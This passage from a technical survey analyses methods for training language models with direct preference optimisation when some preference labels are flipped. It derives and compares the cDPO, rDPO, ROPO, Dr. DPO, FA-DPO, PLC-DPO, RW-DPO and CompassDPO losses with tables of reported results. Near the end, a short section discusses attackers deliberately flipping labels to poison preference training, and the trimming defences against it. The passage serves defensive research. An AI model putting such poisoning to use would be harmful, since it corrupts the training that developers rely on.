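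$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives $q = 0.74$. Flips make every preference look weaker, but they do not change which response the majority favours if $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

A policy that allows for flips should give the recorded label a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$. The negative logarithm of this is the exact loss for noisy labels. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so the exact loss is at most

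$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed this simpler expression in 2023 and called it conservative DPO (cDPO). It is a form of label smoothing, a technique from image classification in which a label counts as slightly less than certain. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a recorded win counts as nine tenths of a win and one tenth of a loss. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives the pull on one comparison:

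$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon.$$

This pull reaches zero when $m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that margin is 2.20, the same margin at which 90 correct and 10 flipped labels for one pair balance under DPO. In cDPO every comparison has this stopping point, even one that occurs only once. If the margin goes past it, the pull becomes negative and training reduces the margin.

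Smoothing therefore prevents the endless growth that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticised in DPO, but it treats wrong labels just like right ones. A policy that can fit each comparison separately will end up assigning 90 per cent probability to a flipped label.

Smoothing also moves the policy further from the true preference. Flips have already reduced the 80 per cent preference to 74 per cent in the data, and training on smoothed labels reduces it to 69 per cent. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call this a bias and find one in the exact loss too, because its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. If each pair has many labels, the exact loss still has its minimum at the true preference $p$, because it fits the flipped probability to the observed share $q$. It also limits the influence of surprising labels. At a margin of −3 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its pull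 is 0.26, against 0.95 for DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did not include the exact loss in their experiments.

### An unbiased loss

Robust DPO (rDPO), their own proposal, is a loss whose average over random flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the true label. Write $L_{+} = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss of a comparison as recorded and $L_{-} = -\log\sigma(-m)$ for its loss with the two responses swapped, and look for a combination $aL_{+} + bL_{-}$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the record is correct, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the two losses change places. The loss for the true order then has an average coefficient of $(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b$, which should be 1. The loss for the false order has $\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b$, which should be 0. Solving the two equations gives

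$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{+} - \varepsilon\,L_{-}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is $1.125\,L_{+} - 0.125\,L_{-}$. rDPO thus subtracts a little of the opposite-label loss, whereas cDPO adds it. Some later papers print the smoothing formula under rDPO's name. The two methods are also easy to confuse in training software, because both take the assumed flip rate from a setting called "label_smoothing". Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists them as separate losses and calls the unbiased one, rDPO, "robust".

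The pull of rDPO on a single comparison is

$$\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Compared with DPO, cDPO lowers the pull by a constant, and rDPO raises it by a constant. The values below are for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Margin $m$ for the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 1.078 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.20 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.225 |
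| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.100 | 0.125 |

This method is meant to resist wrong labels, yet it strengthens their pull. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, and answer that each correct label gains the same amount and correct labels are more numerous. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons of the same two responses, ten have flipped labels. At a margin of 3 in favour of the better response, the 90 correct labels have a total pull of $90 \times 0.172 = 15.5$ and the ten flipped ones $10 \times 1.078 = 10.8$. The difference is 4.7, exactly the pull of 100 clean labels under DPO. When DPO is applied to the data with the flipped labels, its net pull at this margin favours the worse response.

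### Why the average does not protect single pairs

The cancellation depends on correct and flipped labels acting on the same margin, but a large model can adjust each comparison's margin separately. A flipped comparison may then have no correct labels to oppose it, and its rDPO pull never falls below 0.125. Once a comparison is fitted, its margin keeps growing in proportion to the number of updates under rDPO, whereas under DPO the pull fades so quickly that the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of that number.

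The rDPO loss does not stop this growth, because it has no lower limit. For a large margin $m$, $L_{+}$ is close to zero and $L_{-}$ is close to $m$, so the loss is about $-0.125\,m$. A flexible model can keep reducing its training loss by pushing the probability it gives every recorded label, including the wrong ones, towards 1. DPO has a weaker form of the same tendency, while cDPO stops increasing the margin at 2.20.

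The rDPO loss also varies more by chance. For a pair whose better response leads by 3, a correct label gives a loss of −0.33 and a flipped one a loss of 3.42. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.049, the clean DPO loss, but the standard deviation is 1.125, more than twenty times as large. This variation averages out only over many similar comparisons.

### The guarantee and its price

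Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO comes close to the best policy if there are enough comparisons. For a policy with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ comparisons, the shortfall in average reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With clean labels the first factor is 1. When labels are flipped at rate $\varepsilon$, keeping the same bound takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 2.8 times at 20 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

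This result depends on favourable conditions. The proof covers log-linear policies, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model, and it assumes that the SFT model wrote the responses and covered the relevant kinds of answer well. It also limits the size of the parameters, and so assumes away the runaway margins described above. Loosening that limit weakens the guarantee quickly, because a constant in the full bound grows exponentially with the permitted log-ratios. For general neural networks, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues can bound the error in the parameters, but that bound does not shrink to zero however many comparisons are available.

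Their main experiment suits the theory well. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The training data were 10,000 comparisons with clear differences in sentiment, and they flipped each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 updates, rDPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The same simple rule determined every correct label, so correct labels on some reviews could cancel flipped labels on others. The run also made only 1.6 passes over the data, which left little time to memorise individual pairs.

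Smoothing did better when it was used to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing labels is therefore not harmful in general, even though cDPO did harm in the direct comparison.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on real dialogue comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, whose flip rate is unknown. They tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons, and used that value for cDPO too. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the improvement in win rate over the SFT model was 51.2 per cent for rDPO, 45.8 for DPO and 39.2 for cDPO. These results are better evidence of practical value than the film-review results, although the held-out comparisons used to choose the rate also contain errors, and the researchers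 did not tune the rate separately for cDPO.

### What happens when the assumed rate is wrong

Liang and colleagues call a loss noise-tolerant if random flips do not change the preference probabilities that minimise it. DPO is not noise-tolerant because flips move its best probability from $p$ to $q$. For cDPO they give a counterexample with a single pair whose first response always wins. With an assumed rate of 0.1 and clean labels, the best policy gives that response a 90 per cent chance of winning. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, the chance falls to 82 per cent. The two figures are equal only when the assumed rate is one half, and then the policy learns nothing because the best margin is zero in both cases. The appendix to *ROPO* gives the cDPO formula with $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ swapped, which would train the policy towards the rejected response. The proof also works with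 the correct formula, but the swap makes the paper's experimental scores for cDPO hard to interpret.

rDPO is noise-tolerant only if the assumed rate, written here as $\hat\varepsilon$, equals the real one. Setting the average pull to zero shows what a wrong guess does. The best policy gives the favoured response a probability of

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{q - \hat\varepsilon}{1 - 2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

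In the example with a true preference of 80 per cent and a real flip rate of 10 per cent, $q$ is 0.74. Assuming a flip rate of 5 per cent gives an estimated preference of 77 per cent, a partial correction. The correct rate gives 80 per cent, and a rate of 20 per cent gives 90 per cent. A rate of 30 per cent would require a probability of 110 per cent, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit, even with unlimited data. Underestimating the rate is therefore safer than overestimating it. The same formula explains why the margin grows without limit on single pairs. A single label gives $q = 1$, so the required probability exceeds 1 for any assumed rate above zero.

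### ROPO's loss

ROPO, short for robust preference optimisation, does not need to know the flip rate. Its main ingredient is the policy's own probability that the recorded label is wrong, $\sigma(-m)$, used directly as a loss. This quantity and its counterpart for the swapped label always add up to 1. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the average loss is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m).$$

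With the loss $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, randomly flipping labels adds a constant to the expected loss and scales down the rest, so a flip rate below one half does not move the minimum. The gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is the same at a margin of 3 as at −3. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped and all margins have the same size, the flipped labels therefore contribute 10 per cent of the total gradient magnitude, whatever that size is. Under DPO, they would contribute 69 per cent when the margins have size 3.

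This tolerance has a cost. The loss is lowest when the policy is completely certain of the majority's choice, whether the majority is 95 per cent or 55 per cent. Liang and colleagues therefore keep a small amount of the DPO loss, which favours less extreme probabilities and, they suggest, could avoid discrimination against minorities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big].$$

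The setting $\alpha$ controls the balance, and the fraction in front scales the largest pull to 1. With $\alpha = 14$, the value used in the main experiments, the pull is 0.17 at a margin of 3, close to 1 at zero and 0.39 at −3. A flipped label at a margin of −3 therefore pulls 2.3 times as hard as a correct one at 3, compared with twenty times under DPO. Because of the DPO part, the pull levels off at 0.25 for very negative margins instead of falling to zero.

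### Filtering out suspect comparisons

ROPO also removes comparisons during training. After each round it drops the 20 per cent with the highest losses and trains on the rest. In the underlying optimisation problem, every comparison has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to a fixed total. Liang and colleagues prove that the best weights are then all 0 or 1, which amounts to keeping the comparisons with the lowest losses.

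Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss would be a poor basis for this filter. With 30 per cent of labels flipped and a true preference of 60 per cent, a policy must be within 4 percentage points of the DPO optimum before a correct label is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one. For $\sigma(-m)$, being within 50 points of the optimum is enough. But the two losses have different optima, and the one for $\sigma(-m)$ is always 0 or 100 per cent, so being within 50 points of it only means ranking the better response first. For any given model, the two losses also put the comparisons in the same order, because both fall steadily as the margin rises. Any advantage must therefore come from the margins that training produces, and the experiments did find one. Among the 20 per cent of comparisons with the highest losses, about 60 per cent had flipped labels after training with ROPO and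 34 per cent after training with DPO, so even ROPO's filter discarded many correct labels.

ROPO reuses the discarded prompts by sampling three new responses to each and pairing them with the two original responses, always labelling the original as better. It adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. No person or reward model checks the label, which will be wrong whenever the policy's new response is better than the original.

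The experiments used two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and three datasets. UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison consist of instructions and answers, and TL;DR consists of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model or, for TL;DR, with the dataset's chosen summaries. The table gives win rates in per cent with no added flips and with 40 per cent of labels flipped.

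| Model and dataset | DPO, none | DPO, 40% | rDPO, none | rDPO, 40% | ROPO, none | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 82.7 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 51.1 | 44.7 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 55.9 | 54.5 |
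| Llama 2, TL;DR | 56.8 | 35.2 | 54.8 | 46.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

rDPO loses to DPO in all six rows without added flips and beats it in all six with 40 per cent. At 20 per cent each wins three. That is roughly what one would expect of a correction that increases the effect of chance and pays off only when there is a lot to correct. It also fits poorly with the dialogue result of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, where rDPO won on unaltered labels.

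ROPO has the highest score throughout, and its results barely change as more labels are flipped. With Mistral on the unaltered TL;DR labels, it led DPO by 16 points, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset already contained many errors. But ROPO also trains on new pairs that include the model's own responses, which may help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. Liang and colleagues tested the components separately only for Mistral on UltraFeedback. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate by 3.7 points and filtering raised it by another 1.7, while the new responses lowered it by 0.4. Without added flips, the new loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, and the new responses gave the largest gain, 1.6 points. These figures do not support the paper's statement that filtering is the most effective part.

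The results over successive passes give clearer evidence of overfitting than Devanathan and colleagues' experiment could. With Mistral on TL;DR and 20 per cent of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8 per cent after one pass to 48.6 after three, while ROPO's rose from 68.8 to 77.8.

In all these tests the added errors were spread evenly over the data, as the theory assumes. But the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found arise from particular features of prompts and responses, so some pairs are more likely than others to receive a contrary label. A filter that removes the comparisons least plausible under the policy could then discard a minority's sincere preference for short answers along with the misclicks. *ROPO* recommends removing 20 per cent of comparisons from any dataset, though Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share may be too much or too little. Other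 methods, such as *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is wrong.

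## Estimating which comparisons are mislabelled

A method that uses a single flip rate treats every comparison as equally likely to be mislabelled. To estimate the reliability of each comparison separately, a method needs evidence beyond the label, and most methods take it from the policy. If the policy has learned from most of the data that one kind of answer is better, a label that strongly contradicts this may be wrong. But the policy is trained on those same labels. Its margins carry little information early in training, and once it has memorised a wrong label, its margin agrees with that label and no longer helps detect the error.

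### Exponential weights within a batch

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only the losses of the comparisons in one batch, the group that training processes in a single update. If $\ell_i = -\log\sigma(m_i)$ is the DPO loss of comparison $i$ and the batch holds $B$ comparisons, Dr. DPO replaces the average loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big).$$

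Differentiating this gives each comparison its DPO gradient times a pair weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta'}}.$$

The setting $\beta'$ is separate from DPO's $\beta$. When $\beta'$ is very large, all the weights are close to 1 and the method is ordinary DPO. At $\beta' = 1$, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(m_i)$, the probability the policy gives to the recorded label. In a batch with nine correct labels at a margin of 3 and one flipped label at −3, the weights are 1.11 and 0.055. Every comparison then has a pull of 0.052, so the flipped label supplies 10 per cent of the total, compared with 69 per cent under DPO. For a given batch, this loss has the same minimum as the noise-tolerant part of ROPO, so it also pushes the policy towards complete certainty about the majority's choice.

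Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, class Dr. DPO as distributionally robust optimisation, which normally means training against the least favourable reweighting of the data. Dr. DPO's exponential weights do the reverse by favouring comparisons that the policy already fits. A difficult but correctly labelled pair with a margin of −3 gets a weight of 0.055, the same as a mislabelled pair with that margin.

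Published results for Dr. DPO disagree widely. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a win rate of 57 per cent for Dr. DPO on safety data, against 44 per cent for DPO. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares the two methods directly over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and reports that Dr. DPO won 50.3 per cent of the time on average. The size of the margins may explain some of the disagreement. If $\beta$ is small and the margins stay near ±0.2, the weights at $\beta' = 1$ are in the ratio 0.55 to 0.45, and Dr. DPO hardly differs from DPO.

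### Predicting errors from features

Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) tries to predict where annotators go wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compute six features for each comparison. Two are the average length of the responses and the absolute difference between their lengths. The other four are the same two quantities for the policy's log-probability and for the implicit reward. Swapping the two responses leaves every feature unchanged, so the features say nothing about which response won. A logistic regression turns them into an estimated flip probability $\varepsilon_i$, and the loss is

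$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m_i) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\big].$$

This is the exact loss for noisy labels, with a separate rate for each comparison. Its pull is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m_i)}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m_i)+\varepsilon_i}\;\sigma(-m_i).$$

| Estimated flip probability | Pull at $m=-3$ | Pull at $m=0$ | Pull at $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
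| 0 (DPO) | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.262 | 0.400 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.200 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.042 | −0.400 | −0.262 |

At a flip probability of 0.5, the label carries no information and the pull is zero. Above 0.5, the pull is negative, so the policy trains on the opposite label.

Training alternates between the logistic regression and the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss has the same minimum as DPO on clean labels if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip probabilities converge if the policy is right. In practice, the flip probabilities and the policy both start out wrong and learn from the same labels. Training the regression first, as a warm-up, raised the win rate from 53 to 83 per cent in one configuration on HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset, with 20 per cent of labels flipped.

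In the main tests, the researchers used a second logistic model to score each comparison on the same kinds of features, and flipped every label whose score exceeded 0.8. The features therefore fully determined the flips, although FA-DPO was given only the length features in these runs. With 40 per cent of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, the small model Pythia-1B reached a reward accuracy of 70.8 per cent with FA-DPO and 51.9 per cent with DPO. Mistral-7B's win rate over the SFT model was 59.0 per cent with FA-DPO and 35.4 per cent with DPO. Without added flips, Pythia-1B had almost the same win rate with both methods, 66.9 per cent with FA-DPO and 67.0 per cent with DPO.

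These results support FA-DPO when errors follow a rule that its features can express, but they provide little evidence about errors with other causes, such as an annotator's ignorance of the subject. Before adding flips, Xu and colleagues also removed the UltraFeedback pairs with small score gaps, about 30 per cent of the total, on which honest annotators would disagree most. Real disagreement could badly distort the method's estimates. Length was the most common cause of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues examined. If the regression assigned a flip probability above 0.5 to pairs of very unequal length, FA-DPO would reverse every label on those pairs, including labels that reflected an annotator's sincere preference.

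### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) uses only the margin. It keeps running averages of the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the margins during training, and converts each margin to a standard score $z = (m-\mu)/s$. Three weights, which add up to 1, then express how far the comparison looks clean, flipped or tied:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\, e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\, e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\, e^{-|z|/\tau_2}.$$

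The constants $\pi$ set how plausible each state is at the outset, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set how quickly the weights respond to $z$. The corrected loss is

$$q_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] + q_{\text{flip}}\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big] + q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big).$$

The last term always equals the larger of the other two losses, so it pushes the margin towards zero from either side.

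If the constants $\pi$ are equal and both $\tau$ are 1, a comparison with a margin of −3 and a standard score of −1.5 has a flip weight of 0.91 and weights of 0.045 for each of the other two states. This reduces the pull from 0.953 to 0.043. PLC-DPO then mixes the corrected loss with the ordinary DPO loss. The corrected loss has a share of zero during a warm-up, and afterwards its share depends on how clearly one state outweighs the others. With a share of 0.82, the final pull in this example is 0.21.

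Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean when it standardises margins, it can treat a comparison as probably flipped even though the policy agrees with its label. For example, once the average margin has risen to 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a comparison with a margin of 0.5 scores −1.5. If a comparison scores exactly 0 and the constants are equal, its three weights are also equal. No state then has the largest weight, so the comparison gets the full DPO update, even though its score gives the weakest evidence of whether the label is correct or flipped.

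Cho and colleagues report an average win rate against DPO of 60.5 per cent over their 57 combinations, compared with 55.5 for rDPO. The gain came from two of the four training sets. On the other two, which they regard as comparatively clean, the averages were 50.6 and 50.2. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the flip state cut the average win rate from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the tie state cut it only to 57.6. Removing the warm-up and the confidence rule cut it to 48.9, worse than DPO.

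The weights only partly separated wrong labels from correct ones. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.473 on flipped comparisons and 0.197 on the rest. Because unaltered comparisons were four times as numerous, they still received over 60 per cent of the total flip weight, though some of them may have been wrong to begin with. Exact ties were harder to recognise. The average tie weight was 0.094 on pairs with equal scores and 0.084 on ordinary pairs, a smaller difference than in the average flip weight, which was 0.194 on equal pairs and 0.127 on ordinary ones.

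### Learning a weight for each comparison

RW-DPO, released in October 2026, learns the reliability of each comparison along with the policy. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give comparison $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its recorded label as

$$w_i\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

This matches FA-DPO's formula with $w_i = 1-\varepsilon_i$, but here no features restrict the weight. A free weight for every comparison could explain away any label, so RW-DPO charges a penalty for each weight below 1. With $u = -\log w$, the penalty is

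$$\varrho(u) = \lambda u - \frac{u^2}{2a} \ \text{ for } u \le a\lambda, \qquad \varrho(u) = \frac{a\lambda^2}{2} \ \text{ for } u > a\lambda.$$

The penalty rises at rate $\lambda$ at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off, so it stays finite for a complete reversal, $w = 0$.

Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit. RW-DPO then divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, and computes an agreement $g = \tanh(z/2)$ between −1 and 1 from the result $z$. If $g \ge 0$, the policy agrees with the label and the weight is exactly 1. If $g < 0$, the new weight is

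$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\varpi\,(1-g)}{2|g|\,(1+\varpi)}\right\}, \qquad \varpi = \max\Big\{0,\ \lambda + \frac{\log w_{\text{old}}}{a}\Big\},$$

or 0 if $\varpi$ has fallen to zero. Here $\varpi$ is the slope of the penalty at the previous weight. A round of weighted training follows, and the cycle repeats. In the first round only comparisons with $z$ below a chosen cut $-c$ lose weight, where $\lambda = e^c - 1$.

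Luo and colleagues used $c = 0.85$ for language models. With their settings, the weight of a comparison at $z = -2$ is 0.66 in the first round and settles at 0.64. If the comparison's unscaled margin is −3, this reduces its pull from 0.953 to 0.034. The weight is still about 0.54 under the strongest possible disagreement, so these settings never reverse a label. Luo and colleagues consider this caution appropriate because the policy's margins identify flips less sharply in a language model than in their simulations.

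The simulations used a linear model with known preferences. When only comparisons with a clearly better response had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95 per cent of the flipped labels and 0.8 per cent of the correct ones. PLC-DPO flagged 99 per cent of the flipped labels but also 15 per cent of the correct ones. Luo and colleagues prove that, in such a model, RW-DPO recovers the direction of the true preferences and identifies the detectable flips. The proof requires the initial DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction, and it does not cover the language-model settings.

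### A language-model test with known flips

For their language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random and ran each setting with three random seeds. A reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unaltered labels. In the table, a score of 50 means the policy did as well as that baseline, and the ± values are standard deviations over the seeds. rDPO and cDPO were given the true flip rate.

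| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 ± 1.1 | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 41.7 ± 1.8 | 34.5 ± 0.2 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 ± 0.6 | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 40.0 ± 1.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 ± 0.9 | 36.6 ± 0.8 | 29.9 ± 0.6 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 ± 0.5 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | 54.0 ± 1.8 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 ± 0.2 | 53.4 ± 1.2 | 53.7 ± 1.1 | 55.1 ± 2.9 |

As the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent, DPO lost 11 points, while RW-DPO went from 53.4 to 55.1, a rise within the variation between seeds. The researchers chose the cut $c$ from three values using validation loss in one run at 20 per cent flips, then used it for the other runs.

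The researchers also measured how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped comparisons. For RW-DPO the share was 26, 43 and 51 per cent at the three flip rates, roughly twice what chance would give. For PLC-DPO it was 10, 20 and 30 per cent, exactly the chance level. But the two methods had nearly the same win rates, and both beat DPO when the researchers had flipped no comparisons. Identifying the flips precisely therefore cannot explain the result. A simpler explanation is that both methods reduce the large pulls that DPO gives to contradicted labels, which helps whether or not the labels are wrong.

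The figure for PLC-DPO may be misleading, because Luo and colleagues recomputed its weights on the finished model, which may have memorised some of the flipped labels. Cho and colleagues averaged the weights over training and found a clear difference between flipped and unaltered comparisons. RW-DPO also depends on timing. Its win rate was 39.3 per cent after one pass over the data, and its flags became more precise during the second pass.

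### Limiting influence without finding the errors

CompassDPO further supports the simpler explanation. It finds the comparisons with the most negative margins in each batch and mixes some of the reversed-label loss into their loss. The average mixing weight is capped, by default at 0.3, and mixing begins only after the first 30 per cent of training. CompassDPO also moves the highest 30 per cent of losses in each batch part of the way down towards a threshold, which weakens their gradients without discarding the comparisons. When Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, softening the high losses helped more than mixing.

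Their test with flipped labels used Pythia-2.8B and about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The win rates are based on judgements by GPT-4.1 mini, and the safety classifier MD-Judge measured the share of unsafe answers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
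| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

Here too, most of CompassDPO's advantage over DPO is present before any labels are flipped. It leads by nearly 16 points without flips and by 13 with 30 per cent flipped. The flips lower CompassDPO's score by 4.8 points and DPO's by 2.4, although DPO had little gain to lose, since the untrained model already scored 40.2.

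Kim and colleagues deal with uncertainty about preferences rather than with individual errors. Their method, DPO-PRO, requires a soft score $q$, an estimate of the probability that people prefer the recorded response. This could come from several annotators' votes or from a judge model. DPO-PRO trains on the least favourable probability within a set distance of $q$. When the policy already favours the recorded response, that probability is

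$$\hat p = \max\big\{0,\ q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\},$$

and otherwise the square root is added and the result capped at 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.56 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.88, so the method discourages confidence most where opinion is divided. A single vote gives $q = 1$, which makes the square root zero and leaves ordinary DPO. For the usual dataset with one label per comparison, DPO-PRO therefore changes nothing unless the developer first smooths the labels.

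DPO-PRO also did poorly at low noise. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and $\rho = 0.1$, its win rate without noise was 40.3 per cent, against 43.8 for DPO and 44.9 for Dr. DPO. When each label had a 30 per cent chance of being flipped, its win rate was 33.5, against 36.2 and 38.8. It led only at 60 per cent, where it scored 28.0 and the other two 27.0 and 25.5. At that rate most training labels favour the wrong response, so a method can score higher simply by learning less from them. Smaller values of $\rho$ did better with a reward model as judge, reaching 32.6 per cent without noise against 29.8 for DPO. Kim and colleagues state that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but in their results both DPO and Dr. DPO score higher at 30 per cent.

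In a second task, designing reward functions for a maternal health programme, DPO-PRO scored 35.3 per cent without noise and 63.9 per cent with it, while DPO fell from 55.0 to 45.0 per cent. Nothing in the method explains why noise should improve DPO-PRO's score so much, which suggests that the test is unstable.

Hölder-DPO, another method from 2025, uses a loss that protects against mislabelled comparisons. Luo and colleagues call the loss redescending, meaning that a comparison's influence on training weakens again once the policy's disagreement with its label becomes extreme. They say the method can also locate mislabelled comparisons, but its theory bounds the effect of outliers without guaranteeing that the method finds them.

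Deliberate label flips need a different defence, because an attacker can choose the comparisons where a flip does the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study log-linear policies, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features. For these policies, flipping a label always shifts the gradient of its comparison by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features. The size of this shift is the same whichever label is correct, so a developer can calculate it before training.

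Their first method, Trim-$K$, removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible shifts, where $K$ is the most flips the developer expects. Soft-Trim-$K$ lowers their weights gradually instead. Neither method tries to identify the altered labels, so both discard or weaken correctly labelled comparisons too. In a dataset of $N$ comparisons, trimming can move the average gradient on clean labels by as much as $4\beta K/N$, and it removes the pairs whose responses differ most.

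### Mistakes, hard cases and minority views

A contradicted label is often correct as a record of what someone thought. Suppose annotators would choose the better of two responses 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a true margin of 1, and 10 per cent of labels are then flipped at random. If the recorded label favours the worse response, the probability that it was flipped is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.73}{0.10 \times 0.73 + 0.90 \times 0.27} = 0.23.$$

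More than three quarters of such labels are therefore honest judgements. At a true margin of 3, the probability that such a label was flipped rises to 69 per cent, so a contradiction is much stronger evidence of a flip when one response is clearly better.

These figures assume that the true margin is known. Luo and colleagues prove that even then, if a flip and a correct label are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test based on one annotation errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true margin. That is 27 per cent at a margin of 1 and 5 per cent at 3. Finding every flip among $n$ comparisons without error requires margins at least of the order of $\ln n$, which is 9.9 for the 19,852 comparisons in their experiment. Few real comparisons have a margin that large, at which an honest annotator would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 judgements.

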